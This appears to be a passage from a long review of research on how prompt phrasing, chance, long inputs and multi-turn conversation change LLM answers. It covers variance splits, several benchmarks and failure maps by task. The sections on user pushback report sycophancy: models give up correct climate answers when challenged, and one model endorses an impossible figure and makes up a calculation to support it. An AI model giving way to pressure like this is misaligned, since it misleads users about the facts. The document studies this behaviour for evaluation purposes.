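They are less of a problem for *Flaw or Artifact?*. Its judge had the correct answer and the same instructions for all 12 templates of a benchmark, so the wording of those instructions could not create differences between templates. A judge that accepted almost everything could have hidden such differences, but three students marked 3,600 of the answers by hand, and their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is complete, was 0.92 overall but 0.67 on NarrativeQA.

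### Steady averages can hide changing answers

The students' marks also show that individual answers were less stable than the averages. Answers from all 12 templates received the same verdict on only 73 per cent of questions. The figure was 88 per cent on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 52 per cent on GPQA Diamond. On 24 of the 50 sampled GPQA questions, Gemma-2 was right with some templates and wrong with others. The paper concludes that templates have minimal impact on whether answers are correct, which is fair for average accuracy but not for those 24 questions.

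The measure is strict, since one different verdict out of twelve breaks the agreement, but it also counts a question that the model always gets wrong as agreement.

A steady average can hide many changed answers, because gains and losses cancel out. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a model might always get 400 right and 100 wrong, and have an even chance on the other 500 each time the template changes. The number of right answers would then have a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.25), or about 11, which is only 1.1 points of accuracy even though half the answers were random. With 100 such questions the standard deviation would be half a point, the same as Gemma-2's on ARC-Challenge. The students found changing verdicts on 14 per cent of the ARC-Challenge questions they marked, so the two results are consistent.

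For a given type of question, a failure map could therefore give an accuracy that stays about the same across many phrasings. But a user who asks a hard question once might get a wrong answer that another wording would have avoided.

### Telling phrasing from luck

Phrasing may not explain all the changes in answers in *Flaw or Artifact?*. The researchers ran each template only once, and although they always took the most probable token, rounding can still change an answer between runs.

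Suppose a model gets a question right with six of twelve phrasings. Either six phrasings always work and six always fail, or the model has an even chance on every attempt. Running each phrasing again would show which, because every result would repeat in the first case and about half would change in the second. Adding more phrasings would not distinguish the two cases.

Single runs are less of a problem for averages, because luck on different questions mostly cancels out. A researcher can estimate how large a difference luck would produce over a thousand questions and check whether the observed difference is larger. This check isn't possible for a single question run once per phrasing.

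Running the same prompt again often gives a different answer. In Mehta's study, 42.3 per cent of the combinations of model, format and question produced more than one answer over five runs.

The clearest evidence on single questions comes from *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini all 198 GPQA Diamond questions with four versions of the prompt, and ran each version 100 times at temperature zero. One version began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question".

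Whether the prompt said "Please" or "I order you" made no statistically significant difference to GPT-4o's overall results, but it made a large difference on some questions. GPT-4o got one question right 61 percentage points more often with "Please", and another 63 points less often. Chance is very unlikely to explain gaps that large. The standard error of a difference between two sets of 100 independent runs is at most about 7 points, so the largest gap expected from chance alone across 198 questions would be roughly 20 points. Phrasing therefore had a real effect on some questions, but nobody could have predicted which phrasing would do better on a given question.

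Repeating each question 100 times also showed how much a score depends on the standard of success. With the usual GPQA prompt, GPT-4o scored 22 percentage points above the 25 per cent expected from guessing when most runs had to be right for a question to count as passed, 11 points above when 90 runs had to be right, and 5 points above when all 100 did. Meincke and colleagues conclude that at the strictest standard GPT-4o was not significantly better than a random guess. That conclusion is too harsh, because someone who guessed afresh each time would have practically no chance of getting a four-option question right 100 times in a row. The score expected from guessing at that standard is therefore close to zero, not 25 per cent.

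Small edits may have effects that are hard to tell from chance. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, edited 100 descriptions of patients' symptoms and asked two Llama models whether each patient needed care, with ten runs per prompt. Swapping or removing words that showed the patient's gender usually changed less than 5 per cent of the text, and had a detectable effect beyond chance in 2 of 12 tests. Adding expressions of doubt or emotion typically changed more than half of the text, and had a detectable effect beyond chance in all 12.

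The researchers then compared the edits with neutral paraphrases, matched as closely as they could for edit length. Twelve of the 14 effects could no longer be distinguished from the effects of paraphrasing. The models may have been reacting to the change in wording rather than to the patient's gender or tone. A study of how an edit's content affects a model therefore needs repeated runs to measure chance variation and neutral paraphrases to measure general prompt sensitivity.

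In other settings, phrasing clearly affects scores more than chance does. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines models that use images of a robot at work to score its progress on an instruction. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 when the researchers repeated identical requests ten times, and 0.52 when they paraphrased the instruction.

Comparison with repeated runs can make a very inconsistent model look insensitive to rewording. One DeepSeek judge in *JudgeSense* gave the same coherence rating on 63.0 per cent of identical repeats and 62.8 per cent of reworded ones. The difference is only 0.2 points, but the judge's ratings already varied so much between identical runs that rewording could add little further inconsistency. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion from a judge's results on a task if it agrees with itself less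 than 90 per cent of the time on that task.

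## How much of a model's success depends on the question, and how much on its phrasing?

A model gets some questions wrong in every wording and others right in every wording. A failure map can describe these questions, because the result depends on what the user asks. It works less well for questions that the model gets right in some wordings and wrong in others. Researchers split the variation in correctness into a part between questions and a part between phrasings of the same question. The *phrasing share* is the second part as a fraction of the total. Estimates of how much prompts contribute range from 2 per cent to about half, largely because the studies count different things as the prompt's contribution.

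### Splitting the variance

Give each answer a score Y of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model's accuracy over all items and phrasings is p, the variance of these scores is p(1 − p). Now let p_i be the fraction of item i's phrasings that the model gets right. The gap between any score and the overall accuracy is the sum of two smaller gaps:

Y − p = (Y − p_i) + (p_i − p)

Squaring both sides and averaging over all the answers gives the variance on the left and three terms on the right. The term that multiplies the two gaps together averages zero, because the values of Y − p_i cancel out within each item. That leaves

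p(1 − p) = mean of (p_i − p)² + mean of p_i(1 − p_i)

The first term, the item part, is large when some items are much harder than others. The second term is the phrasing part. An item adds the most to it when the model gets the item right in half of the phrasings, and nothing when the model gets it right in all of them or none.

A failure map needs a third level, because its entries describe tasks. If p_t is the accuracy on task t, the gap p_i − p splits in the same way, and the item part becomes

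mean of (p_i − p)² = mean of (p_t − p)² + mean of (p_i − p_t)²

The total variance then has a task part, a part for items within tasks, and a phrasing part.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher tests a model on two tasks with four items each, and words every item in eight ways. For the four items in task A, the model gets 8, 8, 4 and 0 phrasings right, and for those in task B, 8, 8, 8 and 4. A failure map would list an accuracy of 62.5 per cent for task A and 87.5 per cent for task B. Overall accuracy is 75 per cent, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.

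| Part | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Each task is 0.125 from the overall accuracy, and 0.125² = 0.0156 | 0.0156 | 8% |
| Items within tasks | Mean of 0.1719 (task A) and 0.0469 (task B) | 0.1094 | 58% |
| Phrasing | Two of the eight items add 0.5 × 0.5, and the rest add nothing | 0.0625 | 33% |

Now suppose the counts in task A are 5, 5, 5 and 5. Its accuracy is still 62.5 per cent, so its entry on the map does not change, and the task share is still 8 per cent. But the share for items within tasks falls from 58 to 12.5 per cent, and the phrasing share rises from 33 to 79 per cent.

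The two versions of task A call for different behaviour from the user. In the first, rewording can only affect the third item, because two of the others always come out right and one never does. In the second, every item fails in three of its eight phrasings, so rewording is always worth trying if the user can recognize a right answer. A map would have to record stability as well as accuracy to distinguish the two versions.

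### What a share means in practice

A map of failures by task can be useful even when the task explains only a small share of the variance. In the example, 8 per cent of the variance corresponds to a gap of 25 percentage points between the tasks, which most users would want to know about. The share looks small because variance uses squared differences, and because single answers are either right or wrong, so they vary a lot whatever the task.

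The phrasing share is also hard to interpret on its own. Two independently chosen phrasings of item i give different results with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i), so the chance that they disagree on a random item is twice the phrasing part. That chance is 12.5 per cent in the first version of the example and about 30 per cent in the second.

The same share of variance from phrasing is much more worrying in a weak model than in a strong one. Suppose phrasing accounts for half of the variance. At 60 per cent accuracy, the total variance is 0.24, and two phrasings give different results on 24 per cent of items. At 95 per cent accuracy, the total variance is 0.0475, and two phrasings give different results on fewer than 5 per cent of items.

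### Fifteen ways to change a question

In *Brittlebench* (2026, updated in October), Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues give the largest published estimate of the share due to phrasing. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The main results cover six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA, ARC, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA (logical reasoning). They also tested two of the open models on HumanEval (programming problems) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

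The researchers made 15 kinds of change, in four groups. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. "Worst" is the loss from the most damaging change in the group, the figure the paper emphasizes, and "mean" is the average loss over the group.

| Group | Changes | Claude Opus 4.5, worst (mean) | GPT-5, worst (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
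| Word-level | Typos, missing small words, merged words, split words, two kinds of extra spacing | 6.5 (3.2) | 9.3 (5.5) |
| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends | 1.9 (−0.2) | 0.8 (0.0) |
| Added text | A persona, an emotional phrase, an explanatory paraphrase | 1.6 (1.0) | 4.8 (4.3) |
| Paraphrase | New vocabulary, new sentence structure, free rewording | 0.4 (0.1) | 5.7 (5.0) |

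Ordinary rewording therefore had almost no effect on Claude's performance. Padding the prompt made some open models much less accurate. Adding five quotation marks to each end lowered Qwen-8B's accuracy by 16.5 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 21.6.

Romanou and colleagues used an LLM judge to check the four word-level changes most likely to alter a question's meaning, and it flagged only five of 2,400 questions as damaged. In some of these, the change had split a phrase such as "greater than" or removed a word such as "of" from a calculation. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and the judge's labels matched theirs in 94 per cent of cases, so it may have missed some damage that people noticed. People also rated the paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, and about 98 per cent of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

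A question can keep its meaning and still be much harder to read. The typo software had a 50 per cent chance of altering each word. The most damaging change for Claude had a 10 per cent chance of inserting one to ten spaces after any character, which would put about 20 gaps into a 200-character question. Few people type like that, so the word-level losses are better evidence about badly scanned documents than about ordinary users.

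Romanou and colleagues point out that paraphrases written by a model may instead make questions easier for other models by standardizing the language.

GPT-5's results are hard to interpret. The researchers ran it with minimal reasoning, and it scored 74.0 per cent on the original questions, below the 75.7 per cent scored by Qwen-4B, a very small open model. Its losses are also strangely uniform. Ten of the 12 changes other than padding lowered its score by 3.5 to 5.7 points, including one that only put spaces around punctuation marks, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.2. Something besides the wording may have differed between these runs and the baseline. The 5.7-point loss from paraphrasing is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.7 to 12.4 points depending on which benchmarks go into the average. Newer models have superseded both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

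### Half of the variance

Romanou and colleagues split the variance as described above. Phrasing accounted for about half of it in most of the open models, large and small, and for more than 25 per cent in the two commercial models.

These shares depend on the choice of changes. Six of the 15 changes damage the words or spacing, and the researchers acknowledge that a harsher set would raise every model's phrasing share. A set of only paraphrases would presumably lower it for most of these models. The shares are useful for comparing models on the same 15 changes, but they do not measure how much an answer depends on the way real people phrase their questions.

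Phrasing also accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while differences between items mattered more on TruthfulQA, LogiQA, MathQA and ARC. The paper attributes the large effect of phrasing to saturation, meaning that many models now know most of the material, so the remaining variation comes from how they handle the wording. That is plausible for MMLU, where phrasing can account for most of a small variance while changing few answers. It seems less plausible for GPQA, whose questions are at PhD level.

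Guessing might better explain the GPQA results. A model that guesses among four options has a 25 per cent chance of being right on every item in every phrasing. Nearly all the variance in its answers therefore falls within items, and the share attributed to phrasing is close to 100 per cent even though the wording has no effect on the model.

### How much of the phrasing share is luck?

The guessing example shows a weakness in the two-part split, which treats every difference between two answers to the same item as an effect of phrasing. To separate out luck, let p_ij be the chance that the model gets item i right in phrasing j, over many runs. The phrasing part then divides again:

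mean of p_i(1 − p_i) = mean of (p_ij − p_i)² + mean of p_ij(1 − p_ij)

The first term on the right is the real effect of phrasing, and the second is luck. Romanou and colleagues derived an equivalent formula but ran each phrasing only once, so they could not estimate the two terms separately. They assumed that luck was negligible and described their estimate of phrasing's effect as an upper limit.

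Luck often has a considerable effect on results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applied the same kind of split to reruns of identical prompts. When it compared pairs of models on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, using 1,000 answers per question, luck contributed about twice as much to the standard error as the choice of questions. Comparing two phrasings on the same questions is similar to comparing two models, so a single run of each phrasing may be just as noisy.

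Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured luck and phrasing together. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Chat v3.1 answered 200 MMLU questions with five versions of the prompt, at three temperatures, with eight runs of each combination. That made 72,000 answers, whose variance the April 2026 version of the paper divides as follows:

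| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Some items are harder than others in the same category | 43.4% |
| Some items are hard for one model and easy for another | 20.6% |
| Identical prompts give different results (luck) | 19.8% |
| A prompt helps on some items and hurts on others | 7.6% |
| Some subject categories are harder than others | 6.2% |
| A prompt suits one model better than another | 1.5% |
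| A prompt is better or worse for everything | 0.5% |
| Some models are better overall | 0.5% |

The three rows that involve the prompt add up to 9.6 per cent. Including luck brings the total to 29.4 per cent, which is the figure to compare with a phrasing share based on single runs. It is close to the "above 25 per cent" that Romanou and colleagues report for commercial models. The two studies therefore have similar amounts of variation within items, even though one finds the effect of prompt wording negligible and the other finds it substantial.

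The match is partly a coincidence. At least two of the three temperatures must have been above zero, which makes the answers more random, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 ran at temperature zero in the other study. The changes in Messing were also much milder, because a language model reworded the instruction without adding typos or stray spaces. In the harsher study, phrasing probably accounts for more than a third of the within-item variation, but measuring how much more would require repeated runs.

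*ReasonBENCH* (2025), which compares reasoning strategies and models over repeated runs, left about a quarter of the variance unexplained after allowing for the benchmark, the system, the item and how well each system does on each item. If the analysis gave each system its own accuracy on each item, the unexplained variance can only come from luck on individual answers, when the same system answers the same question repeatedly. A quarter is not far from the 19.8 per cent in Messing. The paper attributes only about 1 per cent of the variance to "pure repeat effects", but this figure covers differences between whole runs, such as one run scoring higher than another on the same benchmark.

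### A prompt can matter without being better or worse

The 0.5 per cent in the table above shows that hardly any of the five prompts was consistently better than the others, but the 7.6 per cent shows that the prompt could still decide whether a model answered a particular question correctly. Meincke and colleagues saw the same pattern when "Please" helped GPT-4o a great deal on one question and hurt it just as much on another.

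Confusing the two can make the same data look like evidence for either side. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models read transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons and rate seven aspects of the teaching, using several prompting strategies. They then compared the ratings with how much each teacher's pupils had learned over the year, relative to what would be expected of those pupils. For each rating they calculated a squared error:

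error = (standardized rating − standardized learning gain)²

Prompting strategy accounted for 2 per cent of the variation in this error, and the choice of model for 7 per cent. Hardy and Kim conclude that changing either has little effect, and that trying other prompts will not reliably fix the ratings.

That conclusion is reasonable for someone looking for one prompt that works better everywhere. But the combination of model, prompt and transcript accounted for another 14 per cent, and other combinations that include the prompt accounted for about 8 per cent. A further 24 per cent was a remainder that mixes luck with the combination of all four factors. When one model rates one aspect of one lesson, all of these components could change with the prompt. Together with the original 2 per cent, they add up to about half, which is about the share Romanou and colleagues found for most open models.

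The two halves measure different things. The ratings have no right answer, and a teacher's effect on learning is hard to measure. The prompts were different strategies, one of which asked for step-by-step reasoning, rather than paraphrases. The 2 per cent estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 58 per cent. Still, the arithmetic shows that the prompt can have a small effect overall but large effects on individual cases.

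Whether the question or its phrasing matters more depends on whether someone needs one answer or an average. In an average over 200 questions, luck and variation between individual questions mostly cancel out, because their variance shrinks by a factor of 200. A prompt that is consistently worse for a model lowers the whole average, however many questions there are. In Messing, the consistent effects of the prompt on a given model make up only 2 per cent of the variance of single answers, or about 0.003, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 5 points in the model's score. The choice of 200 questions contributes about 2 points. The prompt therefore matters more when comparing models than the 2 per cent suggests, although two of the three models in this test were not very sensitive to it.

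### Is the rest a scoring artefact?

*Flaw or Artifact?* concluded that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. Rigid scoring probably also caused some of the losses that Romanou and colleagues reported. The models had to put the letter of their chosen answer inside an answer tag, and a program read only what was inside it. With few-shot examples and quotation marks around the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7 per cent. Guessing would score 20 to 25 per cent, so the model must often have failed to give a letter the program could read.

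Claude's results support the same conclusion. In a separate analysis of the three word-level changes that hurt Claude most, the researchers left out questions for which the program could not extract an answer. The average loss was 2.8 points, compared with 5.1 points for the same changes in the main results. Unreadable answers may explain part of the gap. The rest may be due to weighting, because the separate analysis counted every question equally and the main results counted every benchmark equally. Asking Claude to reason step by step reduced the loss only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

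The programming tests are strict in a different way, because the code has to run. Word-level changes lowered Qwen-32B's score on HumanEval from 37.2 per cent to 0.9, largely because the model copied the broken spacing from the prompt into its program. A variable called "number" became "numbe r", and the program would not run. This is a failure for anyone who needs working code, but it does not show that the model misunderstood the problem. On GSM8K, added text raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 53.8 to 65.6 per cent. A persona is unlikely to make a model that much better at arithmetic, so perhaps the extra text led it to present its answers in a form the scoring program could read.

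Better scoring would not reduce the phrasing share to zero. Among the hand-marked answers in *Flaw or Artifact?*, 27 per cent of the questions had both right and wrong answers across the 12 templates. Each of these questions adds at least 0.076 (1/12 × 11/12) to the phrasing part, if only one template differs, and at most 0.25, if the templates split evenly. Averaged over all the questions, the phrasing part is between 0.021 and 0.068. If accuracy were 75 per cent, for illustration, the phrasing share would be between 11 and 36 per cent. This range still includes variation due to luck.

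The high and low estimates are therefore compatible. Average accuracy is fairly steady when the rewording is mild and the scoring is fair. For single answers from the commercial models in these studies, about a quarter of the variance is between answers to the same question, and much of that is chance. Estimates near half come from weaker models, harsher changes to the prompt, or scoring that penalizes the format of an answer.

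### Items are not tasks

If a quarter of the variance lies within items, the other three quarters reflects how much individual questions differ from one another, which does not support a failure map by task. Romanou and colleagues calculated the variance separately for each benchmark before adding up the results, so their figures exclude differences in average accuracy between benchmarks. They also did not group the questions within a benchmark by subject. Three quarters of a model's variance could lie between items even if its accuracy were exactly the same in law, medicine and history.

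The MMLU results in Messing include subject categories, which resemble tasks. These categories accounted for 6.2 per cent of the variance, while the two rows for differences between individual items added up to 64 per cent. A question's subject is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model will answer it correctly. It is a better predictor of how often the model will be right over many such questions, since 6.2 per cent corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9 points between categories. This is a rough estimate because it is based on only four categories. Exam subjects are also broader than many of the tasks a user might name, such as converting units, and narrower tasks could differ more.

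The table also suggests that a map of one assistant's failures may mislead users of another. Differences in which items were hard for which models accounted for a fifth of the variance, while some models being better overall accounted for only 0.5 per cent. *ReasonBENCH* similarly found that which system did better depended heavily on the benchmark.

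## How do long inputs and earlier turns change the answer?

Nearly all the tests described so far gave the model each question alone or after a few solved examples. People who use a chat assistant often paste in a long document first, or reach their question after half an hour of discussion, so the question is only a small part of the prompt. The rest, which users tend to call "context", can affect the answer in four separate ways. Suppose a lease requires two months' notice, and a tenant asks the assistant how much notice it requires.

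| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Total length | The lease has 200 pages instead of two |
| Position of the relevant passage | The clause about notice is in the middle of the lease instead of at the start |
| Irrelevant material | The tenant also pastes in an old lease that required one month |
| Earlier turns | The tenant has already insisted that the answer is one month |

The prompt always contains the clause, and the right answer is always two months, so these changes preserve the meaning, as the rewordings in earlier sections did. A model that switches to "one month" after any of them is showing prompt sensitivity.

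### Long documents

In the best-known early study, *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question with up to 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy was highest when the passage came first or last and lowest when it was somewhere in the middle. At the worst positions, GPT-3.5 did worse than when it had no passages and answered from memory.

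A longer prompt can lower a model's performance even when the model finds the right passage. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding tasks. Their performance fell by between 13.9 and 85 per cent as the input grew, although they could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly and the inputs were well within the lengths their developers say they can handle. Distracting material does not explain the loss, and neither does the position of the evidence, since a similar loss occurred when the evidence came immediately before the question.

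In the lease example, a model might quote the notice clause perfectly and still work out the wrong date for the tenant's letter. Length should therefore do less harm when the model only has to find something than when it also has to reason about what it finds. The paper's proposed remedy is to have the model recite the relevant evidence before solving the problem, which turns a long task into a short one.

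The harm from irrelevant material depends on its kind. Meaningless padding, such as the stray quotation marks that Romanou and colleagues added, has little effect on strong models.

A wrong answer mentioned in passing is more harmful. In *EcoEval*, a 2025 climate benchmark, Lechtenbörger, Pataranutaporn and Maes asked eight models for figures such as the share of the planet's extra heat that the oceans have absorbed, then asked again while stating a belief in a wrong figure. Responses shifted towards the user's figure 31.7 per cent of the time when it was half the true one, 18.9 per cent when it was double, and 10.6 per cent when it had the wrong sign, which is often absurd. Plausible errors seem to have misled the models most easily. On 20 simple yes-or-no questions, stating a wrong belief lowered no model's score by more than two answers, and two models did slightly better.

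Position and padding effects have shrunk since 2023. Models can now find passages that GPT-3.5 would have missed, and stray characters barely affect the strongest ones. Length alone still had a large effect in late 2025. Newer models may well be less affected, but a model that can quote accurately from a 200-page document may still reason poorly about it.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Earlier turns can hurt performance more than any of the rewordings discussed so far. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one original problem, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the other facts one at a time, in whatever order suits the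 conversation.

The right answer is 5 hours, because 8 snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12 an hour. A model that answers before receiving the fact about melting will say 3 hours. That answer is reasonable given the earlier facts, but the model has to drop it when the last fact arrives.

The researchers prepared 600 instructions for six tasks:

- writing Python functions
- writing database queries
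- writing commands for other software
- solving school mathematics problems
- writing captions for tables
- summarizing about 20 documents with citations

The researchers tested 15 models, running each instruction ten times in each format, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal.

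When the instruction was split across several messages, scores were 39 per cent lower on average than when the model received it whole in the first message. This is a relative fall, so a model that would have scored 90 would drop to about 55. Scores fell in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task. The exception was Cohere's Command-A, which gained 0.2 points on captions. Scores fell even though the split version gave models several attempts at tasks with a right answer.

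Splitting an instruction also rewords it, so Laban and colleagues ran a control in which the model received all the pieces at once as a bulleted list. Scores were 95.1 per cent of those for the original instruction. Rewording therefore lowers scores by about 5 per cent, and most of the remaining loss comes from spreading the same information over several turns. In a smaller test of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, scores fell when the instruction was split over just two turns, and splitting it further made little difference.

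### Lower ability or less reliability?

A lower average could mean that a model can no longer do the task, or that it does the task less consistently. To separate the two, the researchers looked at the ten scores from repeated runs of each instruction, on a scale from 0 to 100, and calculated

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly the score in a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. When an instruction was split across messages instead of given in one, aptitude fell by 16 per cent on average and unreliability rose by 112 per cent. Good and bad runs of the same split instruction were about 50 points apart. Models that were more reliable with complete instructions lost that advantage when the instructions were split.

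Laban and colleagues conclude that models lose a little ability and a lot of reliability, but their definition of aptitude makes that conclusion more likely. In four of the six tasks, a right answer scores 100 and a wrong one scores 0. Suppose a model succeeds in all ten runs with the complete instruction and in only two of ten with the split one. Its aptitude, the 90th percentile score, is 100 both times, while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. A user would see success fall from 100 to 20 per cent and might reasonably call that a loss of ability. The small fall in aptitude means only that the models could usually still do the task some of the time.

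Removing the random choice of tokens helps much less in a conversation than with a single message. Lowering GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 0 reduced its unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when it received complete instructions in one message, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 when the instructions were split across several. About 30 points remained even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0. A likely reason is that every reply becomes part of the next prompt. A small difference, such as "Queens, New York" in one run and "New York City" in another, can lead to different follow-up messages, which make the conversations drift further apart.

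### Does restating everything help?

In a further experiment on the four tasks with right and wrong answers, the simulated user ended the conversation with a message that repeated every piece of the instruction, but this helped only partly.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| As a bulleted list, in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
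| In pieces over several turns | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| In pieces, with everything repeated at each turn | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| In pieces, with everything repeated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

The final summary recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss. It contained all the facts in the bulleted list, but GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than with the list alone. The main difference between the two prompts was the earlier conversation, including GPT-4o's own wrong attempts. The list alone is roughly the prompt the model would get if the user started a new conversation with those facts.

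The paper gives several reasons why earlier turns lead to worse answers. Models offer complete solutions too soon, filling the gaps with guesses, and then rely too heavily on those solutions when new facts arrive. They also pay most attention to the first and last turns, which resembles the known position effect in long documents. Long replies make these problems worse because they give models more chances to make unfounded assumptions. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote replies about a third longer than the others and did no better in conversation.

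Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the underlying problem is that models misunderstand what the user wants, not that they lack capability. They report a method that significantly reduces the loss across a range of models. The two explanations overlap, since a model that answers too early is also guessing what the user wants. If Liu and colleagues are right, developers could fix much of the problem without making models more capable in other ways.

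The loss in an average chat could be higher or lower than 39 per cent. Laban and colleagues think they probably underestimated it, because their simulated user always supplied every necessary fact in the end, and real users may not. But many real users give most of the facts in their first message, and they can tell the model when it has guessed wrong. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the loss could be quite different in current assistants.

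### Right answers abandoned under challenge

A user can also change an answer by objecting to it. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London tested this in *Can we trust AI on climate information?*, a report they presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a republished UN News article, describes the method. The researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and finally with fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned correct answers, and some could be led to deny that carbon dioxide is the main cause of climate change.

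*AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten did so at the first sign of disagreement. Eight tenths of the fall is 25 to 28 points, so a first objection probably overturned about a quarter of the correct answers. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) states that every model gave up on providing correct answers after repeated prompting, but a fall of about a third means that most answers survived.

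The report does not show which assistants are most likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, points out that the report gives a score for each of the 33 named models in its test of climate knowledge. For the challenge test, it names only two of the 15 models, as examples, and gives no results by model. A user therefore can't tell whether a particular assistant abandoned 5 per cent of its correct answers or 60 per cent.

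Illingworth ran a similar test on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with 27 conversations about three false climate claims. None of the three assistants changed its answer at the first objection. If a first objection overturned a quarter of answers, as the UNESCO figures suggest, about seven of the 27 would have changed. Claude and Gemini began every reply by saying the claim was still false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations, and in four of those five it stopped after the user claimed to be a climate scientist. Three claims are too few to rank the assistants, and no longer calling a claim false is a milder failure than endorsing it. But the results suggest that the average for 15 unnamed models may be a poor guide to any one of them.

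Lechtenbörger and colleagues also found large differences between models. In their two-turn conversations, the user replied to the model's first answer with either "I don't think that is true" or a figure twice the correct one. The models gave way in 8.3 per cent of cases to the plain denial and in 22.8 per cent to the wrong figure. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, first gave the correct answer, that the oceans had absorbed about 93 per cent of the extra heat. It then accepted the user's impossible figure of 180 per cent and made up a calculation to support it. Grok 4 was among the models that gave way least.

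A chatbot's answer also depends on how the user phrases a claim. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for *sycophancy*, the tendency to put agreeing with the user ahead of accuracy. The models showed almost no sycophancy when the user phrased a claim as a question, but their sycophancy score was 24 percentage points higher when the same claim took another form, such as a statement of belief. "Is the notice period one month?" may therefore get a more accurate answer than "I believe the notice period is one month."

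An assistant should give way when the user has spotted a real mistake. The United Nations University (UNU) summarizes a study, SycEval, in which challenges moved three assistants to a correct answer in 43.52 per cent of cases and to a wrong one in 14.66 per cent. UNU takes this as a sign that models are more likely to correct themselves than to abandon the truth. That does not follow from the two percentages alone, because they also depend on how many of the first answers were wrong. A model that starts with mostly wrong answers has more chances to improve than to get worse. A better test is whether an assistant gives way more readily when the user is right than when the user is wrong.

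Most of this evidence concerns climate facts, about which much has been published. KhudaBukhsh, whose group has studied conversational pressure using films and novels, cautions that researchers do not know how models respond to it in broader, more complex settings. Under pressure, a model might abandon a correct reading of a lease more easily than a well-known scientific finding, because the lease is its only evidence for that reading.

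### The same item inside and outside a failure region

A *failure region* is a describable set of cases in which a model errs unusually often. Stringham and colleagues' threshold for a warning, one wrong answer for every two right ones, is a convenient boundary for such a region. The table applies it to two of the strongest models that Laban and colleagues tested. It shows the percentage of correct answers, with bold type where errors exceed the threshold.

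| Task | GPT-4.1, one message | GPT-4.1, several turns | Gemini 2.5 Pro, one message | Gemini 2.5 Pro, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 72.6 | 97.4 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | **46.0** | 97.3 | **43.8** |
| Commands for other software | 94.7 | **62.9** | 97.8 | **36.3** |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 70.7 | 90.2 | **64.3** |

Neither model would need a warning for any of these tasks when given complete instructions, but when the same instructions arrive in pieces, GPT-4.1 needs two warnings and Gemini 2.5 Pro needs three. Ordinary benchmarks mostly send one complete question, so a map based on them would describe only how the models perform at the start of a conversation.

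Here the task matters even more in a conversation than in a single message. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on the four tasks differ by at most 8 points when it gets the full instructions in one message, but by as much as 32 when they are spread over several. Writing commands for other software goes from its best task to its worst. Someone who compared the tasks using only complete instructions would have seen little reason to map failures by task, and their ranking would have misled anyone who works things out with the assistant step by step.

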